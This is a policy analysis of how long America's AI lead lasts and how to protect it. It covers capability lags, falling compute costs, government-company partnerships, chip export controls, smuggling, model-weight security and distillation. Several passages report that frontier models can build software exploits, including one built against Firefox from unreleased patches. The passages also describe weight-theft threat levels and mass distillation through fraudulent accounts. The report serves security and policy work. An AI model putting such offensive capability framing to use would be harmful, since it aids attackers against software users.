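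Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much the choice of test matters. It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general index when it appeared in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The British and American testing bodies then jointly tested its hacking ability, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software weaknesses, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the general index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

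Another way to measure the gap is by how long a follower takes to match a particular dangerous capability. Anthropic announced Mythos in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it also has strong abilities of this kind. The gap by this measure is about four months, shorter than Barry's, because a model can match one capability and still be weaker overall. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.3's hacking abilities in September.

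### Is the lead growing or shrinking?

The evidence doesn't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed to between four and seven. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder. Raschka's December figure doesn't yet show such widening, though new restrictions on training would take time to affect finished models.

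The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". According to Lyptus, the length of hacking task that the best models can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models are 5.7 months behind. So open models should manage tasks about half as long as closed ones can. If the doubling time fell to under three months, the same lag would limit them to tasks a quarter as long.

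A country can therefore stay ahead for years even though each capability remains exclusive for only a few months, because it keeps developing new ones while its followers acquire the old ones.

### Open models are not the same as Chinese models

Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they measure different gaps. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, by Raschka's calculation. So the United States was about three months behind China in open-weight models while leading overall.

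The gap between open and closed models can change without any change in how well Chinese companies build models. It would almost disappear if OpenAI published the weights of its best model. It would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, but the national lead would stay the same.

The relevant lead in a contest between governments is the national one, counting unreleased models, but for criminals and terrorists it is the gap between open and closed models.

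### The falling cost of a capability

Once a model can do something, doing it soon becomes much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 13-fold a year on average. For example, in January 2025, getting 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

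At that average rate, a 13-fold drop per year, a task that costs $1,000 now will cost about $277 in six months and about $77 in a year.

But prices don't fall at a constant rate. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If each rate held for a full year, the same $1,000 task would cost:

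| Rate of fall | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year (new capability) | $115 | $13 |
| 13-fold a year (average) | $277 | $77 |
| 4.7-fold a year (two years old) | $461 | $213 |

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do a real task at about this price. With $1,000 of compute, it could build an attack on the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

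The price of such an attack may not fall at the same rate as the price of answering exam questions or playing chess. AISI's hacking tests provide a rough check. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall, close to the 2.4-fold fall expected from the average rate. The fall was much larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for a model released five months earlier. These are advertised prices, and companies may be selling below cost.

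If the average rate holds, someone with a tenth of the money waits about 11 months longer for the same capability. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 when it first becomes possible. A government can pay for it at once. A criminal gang with $10,000 can afford it after about 11 months, and a person with $1,000 after a little under two years. At the faster rate for new capabilities, the gang would wait about six months.

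This applies to the cost of using a model. Poorer groups still can't afford to train a frontier model, so they depend on others to build one and give them access. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears because closed models are rapidly getting cheaper too. That is true for customers choosing between them, and the lower prices help users such as small hospitals. But a cheap closed model is of little use to a criminal if its safeguards work. The criminal has to wait until an open-weight model with the same ability is available at a price they can afford.

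The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models within a year. If that still holds, people will be able to run something like today's best models at home by the end of 2027, and neither an AI company nor a cloud provider could see what they were doing.

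## What forms can a partnership take, and what does each side give?

New AI capabilities stay exclusive for only a few months, so a government and its companies need to settle how to work together before the next one arrives. Partnerships can range from a signed promise to a state laboratory that builds the models itself.

| Form | Who owns the models | Who pays | Who decides on release | Who answers for failures |
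|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Government contract | The company | The government, for what it orders | The company, except for versions made for the government | The company for the product, the agency for how it uses it |
| Public-private partnership | Usually the company | Both sides, though mostly private investors so far | Whoever the agreement names | Both sides, as the agreement divides it |
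| Partnership with allies | A joint project | Several governments and companies | Mainly the leading government | The governments, to their own voters |
| State-run project | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The government |

Partnerships often mix these forms. OpenAI, for example, has signed the White House accord, sells to the Pentagon, and will rent a data center on a site that is partly federal land.

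### From a promise to a state project

The accord of September 2026 leaves almost everything to the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. But the companies share no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a model that satisfies one company's auditor might fail another's.

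A contract gives the government more say, but only over what it buys. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies still own their models and can sell them to other customers.

In a public-private partnership, both sides put resources into a shared project and negotiate the other terms. The government may also take shares in the company. In 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about 9.9% of the company and no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such a stake pays off if the company does well, but it gives officials little control over what the company releases.

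Partnerships can also include allied governments. In June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, a US program that applies AI to science. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years if its legislature approves the money, and eleven joint teams will do the research, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. and Japan Commit $1 Billion to Joint Quantum and Advanced Computing* (2026). The partnership covers shared research but gives neither country a say over the other's frontier models.

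The usual model for a state-run project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, writes that the US government hid the project's funding from Congress and even from the vice president, and shut Britain and Canada out of decisions although both had contributed research and scientists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a state takeover of today's AI companies is very unlikely because the government would have to pay their market price, which runs to trillions of dollars, or seize them and fight the owners in court.

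Some politicians want state-run AI anyway. Italy's Five Star Movement called for it in September 2026 to protect public institutions from the influence of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) replies that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national control.

### What governments give

The government's most visible contribution is land with room for power plants. In 2025 the US Energy Department listed 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build (AP, 2026). One is a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans a data center there that would use 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten nuclear power plants produce. It also plans 10 gigawatts of new generation, nearly all from natural gas. Japan is providing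 $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement, and SB Energy is investing $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the local utility, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

OpenAI took a 20-year lease on the Ohio data center site in August 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that if OpenAI abandons the lease, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. If the sale brought in too little, Nvidia would make up the difference, up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete. The energy and commerce secretaries were deeply involved in the project, but the guarantee comes from Nvidia rather than the government.

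Other sites follow the same pattern. At Paducah, Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy will build and own its power supply. Private investors are to pay the full cost, more than $100 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, chose a company to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at its Savannah River site in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026).

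These projects are slow compared with a lead of three to ten months. The builders expect to finish Paducah in 2031, so it can't help the United States hold its present lead, though it may affect who has the most compute in the 2030s. Building on federal land doesn't remove local obstacles. Paducah's power agreement still needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulator, and more than 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near their home, according to a Gallup poll cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026).

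Direct public funding is much smaller. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies, about a twentieth of Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The program helps scientists use AI, mostly in subjects such as cancer, the power grid and new materials, but some of the work directly addresses catastrophic misuse. Several agencies will use AI to spot unusual biological threats early, and another project will trace nuclear material, or debris from a nuclear explosion, to its source. The mission also aims to speed up the design of nuclear weapon components, which is likely to worry rival governments.

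Governments also have information that no company can buy. CSET notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on because sharing it would reveal how an agency got it. Agencies can still teach companies how the government protects its secret facilities. The US cybersecurity agency has already run exercises with companies on AI incidents, and CSET suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, as a single point of contact.

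The US AI Exports Program helps companies sell American chips and models abroad as a package. The government can also offer companies legal protection at home, for example by publishing standards that count as reasonable care if someone sues them.

### What companies give

In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and six others smaller sums (MeriTalk, *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*). In July the Department of Energy (2026) had counted just over $800 million in support from partners.

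A dollar of computing credit usually costs the supplier less than a dollar to provide, and it is worth less than a dollar of cash to a scientist, who can spend it only with that supplier. Amazon's credits, for instance, go toward contracts that agencies already have with Amazon. The credits are also partly marketing, because a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's system may well remain a customer after they run out.

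For preventing misuse, early access to new models matters more, both for government testers under the June order and for defenders such as the makers of Firefox. Companies also see attacks that intelligence agencies may miss. CSET mentions that Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to watch for attackers.

Skilled staff are the hardest thing to share. The few people who can do this work can earn far more by building products, and many of them are foreigners. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) says they will have to believe that the work makes many countries safer and does not merely serve one. A government that barred foreigners from security work would lose many of the people it needs.

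### Belfield's allied partnership

In a paper dated September 2024 and released in July 2025, Belfield makes a detailed case for a project that the United States would lead and its allies would join. Its members would include countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they would buy chips, build a very large computing cluster in the United States, and train frontier models on it.

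People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter program is a better comparison, because AI has far more military value than particle physics and he would exclude rivals. In that program, the United States leads, a private company builds the aircraft, and allies get technology and subcontracts according to what they pay.

He ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

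| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (tested well before use) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (little harmful racing) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (unlikely to provoke conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its own operators | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and it would be a mistake to compare the options by counting how often each ranks first. The allied project ranks last on feasibility, and it can offer safety and peace only if it gets started.

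Belfield sees three advantages for the United States, one of which is sharing the cost. In 2024 he put the cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million, and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. The cluster would cost about ten times as much. Few companies could risk that alone, but several governments and private investors could divide it. This argument is weaker now that private companies are willing to finance sites as large as Portsmouth and Paducah.

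The argument from resources has held up better. The United States designs the best chips but depends on Taiwan to make them and on the Netherlands for the chipmaking machines. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap energy. If Washington shut its allies out, they could in theory put these resources into their own project. Belfield doubts they would, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, but he thinks the possibility gives them some leverage.

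He also expects a shared project to behave better than a secret national one. Allies and companies would want to see evidence before they paid for the next stage, so someone would have to produce and defend it. An adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because several governments would find it hard to plan one in secret. And with most of the world's advanced chip supply, the project should be far enough ahead to test without rushing.

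The drawbacks are that the United States would have to share decisions and benefits, and that each new member would give spies another way in. The most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, was a British citizen. In response, Belfield proposes keeping the cluster on American soil with American agencies guarding it. Staff would face intrusive vetting and travel restrictions, and would work in windowless rooms without their phones. He admits these measures would slow research and put many people off.

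His answer on how decisions would be made is less satisfactory. Consensus could produce deadlock, and majority voting could leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide after consulting the others. But then the allies can restrain it only by threatening to leave, and that threat becomes much weaker once a dangerous model is in an American data center and the project no longer needs more Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips.

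The project would grow in stages:

1. The members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster and train one frontier model, with strict security and testing throughout.
3. If that works, they repeat it with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects join. Chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, for a set period.
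5. Rivals such as China stay outside, but inspections and shared test results reassure them about what the project is doing.

Users could access the finished model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could hold copies of the weights. To support the project, Belfield proposes an international inspection agency and an agreement on who may buy advanced chips.

### The coalition security enterprise

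Philip Zelikow, who directed the 9/11 Commission, and his co-authors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, want a narrower partnership. Their "coalition security enterprise" would work out what hostile governments and terrorists could do with the best AI, and prepare defenses. They leave open whether governments should also push to build AGI.

Zelikow and colleagues proposed an official body to act as an intermediary between the governments and the companies. Its experts would work inside the companies, protect each company's secrets from the others, and stay separate from regulators. The American and British AI safety institutes, now CAISI and AISI, would lead. Other allies could join the core group if they had something to contribute, and a looser group of countries that supply AI hardware might even include China.

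Much of the work would be testing commercial models. But an enemy could train a model on military or criminal data that no company has, for purposes no company would consider. So the enterprise would build models with the "capacity to do terrible harm" to learn what they can do and what signs would show that someone else is making one. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle the dangerous virus. They want this work regulated as strictly as the most dangerous biological research.

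The companies would supply models, computing power and people. In return, they would get long-term contracts, help with permits and electricity for urgent defense projects, and clearer rules on liability. The president could also force them to take part. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, he could claim Nvidia's chips for defense work. Zelikow and colleagues think partnerships should not rely too much on such powers, because unwilling companies make poor partners.

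The government would attach conditions to its help. Favored AI companies might have to serve other businesses and countries on fair terms, just as nineteenth-century railroads had to carry goods for any customer. The government might also limit the companies' acquisitions of suppliers and competitors.

### Competition, capture and concentrated power

Belfield's project would end most competition at the frontier. He accepts that it would reduce the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", add bureaucracy, and leave less room for different approaches. But competition among American companies is also dangerous, because in the race model how careful each company can be depends on its lead over its closest rival. A merged project could be more careful, because its closest rival would probably be a Chinese company several months behind.

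The project could easily waste those months, though. The F-35 program is notorious for running late and over budget. A fighter that arrives several years late is still useful, but a delay of even one year would erase a lead of three to ten months.

Zelikow and colleagues would let companies go on competing, so those the government favors could use its help against the rest. The Ohio site shows how companies' interests can overlap. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first half of the site, will own part of SB Energy, and has discussed lending OpenAI the money to buy the chips. OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy. This may be a sensible way to finance such a large project, but competing chip makers cannot sell to that half of a campus that stands partly on public land.

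Capture occurs when companies come to control the policy that should restrain them. Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge that it might begin when a government relies on AI companies for its defense and so has an interest in their profits. Owning shares would strengthen that interest. OpenAI reportedly discussed offering the government a 5% stake, and Trump has said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI reaches the $1.4 trillion valuation it wants, 5% would be worth $70 billion. If holding back a dangerous model then cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper, so officials would have a reason to allow its release.

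Trump argues that public stakes would let Americans share in the gains. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration is divided. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, hopes the government won't take stakes, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power.

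Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want the government involved so that they can shift their legal liability to it. Karp is not a neutral observer, since Palantir also profits from government work, but the incentive he describes is real. If officials have approved a model, its developer can cite that approval in court when someone misuses it. Official safety standards carry a similar risk. They can protect the public if independent experts write them, but under the White House accord the companies meet to develop standards themselves.

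Both proposals also concentrate power. Belfield's would put the most capable models in one cluster, with one government making the final decisions. He wants Congress and the courts to oversee it, and he warns that Cold War secrecy helped exaggerated fears about Soviet bombers and missiles go unchallenged. The coalition enterprise would leave commercial models with several companies. But a small, secretive group would hold some of the most harmful models ever built, and a thief or corrupt official would need only one of them to do serious harm.

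The coalition enterprise looks like the better place to start. It would give governments the threat assessments and defenses they need without giving one organization control of all frontier AI. Governments could also close it if it failed. The case for Belfield's project would be stronger if the companies wanted to slow down and could not find another way to do it together.

### China and Europe

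China's government concentrates on advanced chips, which its companies lack most. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion at the time. Several cities also give AI companies vouchers for renting computing power. Belfield notes that China has tried for decades to build its own complete chip supply chain, without success. Chinese AI companies own their models and often publish the weights, but they have to register public chatbots with the state's internet regulator. This gives the state more say over release than the American government has under its voluntary accord.

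The European Union has money for computers but few companies that could use them to build a frontier model. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is a little over €4 billion each, and the Paducah campus alone would cost more than twice as much as all seven.

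On that budget, Europe's computers give it little leverage over Washington. The Dutch machines that make advanced chips give it much more.

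## How can a lead be protected from theft and copying?

A rival can close part of a gap in AI without discovering anything itself, by obtaining the leader's chips, stealing its model weights, or training on its models' answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between the part of China's AI capability that comes from its own compute, talent and data and the part it gets from the United States by these routes. Better protection can reduce only the second part, so its effect on the lead depends on how large that part is.

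### How chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, decides how powerful a chip has to be before its seller needs an export license, and which countries and customers the requirement covers. The controls extend to many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories use American technology. They also cover chipmaking machines, so that China cannot easily make the restricted chips itself.

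BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI models, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

US policy has changed direction several times, as AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recount.

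- In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- In October 2023, it tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them. It also covered Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.
- In January 2025, it announced a worldwide license requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it.
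- In April 2025, the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It agreed to grant them in July, but Beijing then reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.
- In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips.

BIS carried out the H200 decision in January 2026 and now considers each application separately, where before it would normally have refused. Sellers have to show that American customers have enough chips, and the US government takes 25% of the proceeds, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Far fewer may have arrived, because Beijing has also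 limited H200 purchases.

### The rules in December 2026

Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off-limits to China, but until recently a Chinese company could legally rent them in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this.

Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each, a very small cluster for training AI. Data centers that already exceed this limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

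The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need licenses, except for some preapproved companies. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its license requirement for exporting model weights, although the Commerce Department had separately restricted two Anthropic models in June.

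Data centers need no license for compute that Chinese customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show someone. This exemption could be very large. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs such systems and also trains advanced AI models. It is probably the main customer of the company that runs Malaysia's two largest sites for Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The same chips can serve both purposes, so US officials would have to find out how ByteDance is using them.

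The rule may also face legal challenges. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law to cover such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Data center operators who relied on the earlier advice will have a good argument in court.

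### Rented and smuggled chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that chips rented abroad supply about 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled chips about 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. By that estimate, the older controls either allowed or failed to stop almost half of China's AI compute.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each seemed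 to sell.

The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute at the time. The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

The US government has had very few people to check where chips end up. In 2025 it had only eight export-control officers abroad, one of them in Southeast Asia. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds them. Site visits can help enforce the controls. In December 2025 an officer went to a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers and was shown dummies. The visit helped prosecutors build a case over at least $510 million worth of servers that they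 say went to China.

Chips could also report their own location. Nvidia has built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said for years there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), from the German financial site Aktiencheck. He added that no single company could stop it, because Nvidia sells to computer makers who resell the chips.

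Stricter rules on renting chips may increase smuggling, because small Southeast Asian data centers that have only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers. Enforcement therefore has to improve on renting and smuggling at the same time, and it is not clear that the White House wants this. According to ChinaTalk, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and Commerce, which has to enforce it, had allegedly been stalling.

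### Do the controls slow China down?

Chip rules take time to affect models, so most of the evidence on the November rule is still a forecast. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It projects that for each tenth of this rented compute the rule cuts off, China's frontier compute would be a little over a month behind where it would otherwise be at the end of 2028. Cutting off half would put China five or six months behind.

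The delay in China's models would probably be shorter. IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to one, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Compute evidently matters less to a follower than to a leader. But Chinese companies also need chips to run their models for customers, and controls also limit that.

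Critics argue that controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Huang said in September 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were "nanoseconds behind us". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese developers had begun running leading models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and training some models on them. It also suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods, which they published. In 2026 Huawei said its next training chip would arrive three quarters earlier than planned.

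The controls plausibly sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips, but that effort began long before 2022. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the H20 and the H200 when Washington was willing to allow the sales. If China protects its chipmakers even when American chips are available, selling it more chips won't do much to hold those chipmakers back. IFP makes this argument and adds that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total compute instead of replacing Chinese ones.

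China's output of AI chips is also still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Export controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, singles out the advanced lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML may not sell to China.

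Chip controls probably give Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips, but also make it much harder for them to succeed. The second effect looks much larger for the next few years. The outcome in ten years is harder to predict, because China may eventually learn to make the chipmaking machines and memory it lacks. The controls are therefore better suited to gaining a few years for safety work than to keeping China behind permanently.

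### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without needing the compute to train it. Running the model for millions of users would still take a lot of chips, so chip controls limit what a state can do with a stolen model, but they hardly limit a criminal gang, which could do serious damage with a few rented servers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand. These levels are the usual way to describe how secure a developer is.

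| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading spy agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
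| 5 | A leading spy agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe attackers instead of listing products to install because a company is only as secure as its weakest point. Even strong encryption does little good if an employee can copy the weights onto a laptop. The basic measures are to keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them, and monitor those people closely.

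The size of a model's files also helps the defender. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If a company lets only 1 megabyte a second leave the protected machines, a thief would need more than 32 days to copy a model that size, and someone might notice in that time. A limit this strict is easier to apply to a research cluster than to a service that constantly sends answers to customers.

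A company could reach level 3 with enough money and discipline, but level 5 requires defending against attackers whose expertise *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes as "years ahead of the public state of the art". A company that relies on public knowledge cannot prepare for unpublished methods. The National Security Agency can help because it studies such methods and uses some of its own.

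State attackers also have powers that companies lack. They can recruit or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before it is delivered, and draw on their country's telecommunications companies. Defending against this takes counterintelligence and thorough background checks, which are government work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. Nevo also expects AI to make weaker attackers more capable, so a gang may soon be able to carry out attacks that only a spy agency can manage now.

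Security on this scale would slow research and cost a great deal, and a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its competitors. The government therefore has reason to set a common standard as well as offer advice. Companies also need to plan for security early, because designing a secure data center is much easier than rebuilding one that is already running.

Even perfect protection of weights would leave researchers' knowledge exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind new models, and finds 44 ways to steal them. Weights are stored in a few files, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The knowledge may also be worth more than the weights, because a stolen model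 is out of date within months, while a thief who learns how it was made can keep using the method.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a strong model's skills without breaking in or getting access to its weights. The developer gives the strong model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones.

Distilling a model is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its developer pays for about a hundred attempts to get one good solution, whereas a company that distills the trained model may pay for a single answer.

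Companies routinely distill their own models, using a model's outputs to train a cheaper version. DeepSeek, for example, used 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model to train a small one, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against its owner's terms.

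### The accusations and China's reply

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechInformed reports that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, and that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of "free-riding" in a memo to Congress earlier that month.

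In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That is about eleven times its earlier count, but distillation may not have grown that much, because the two counts cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at finding the accounts. The practice clearly continued after Anthropic's public accusations in February.

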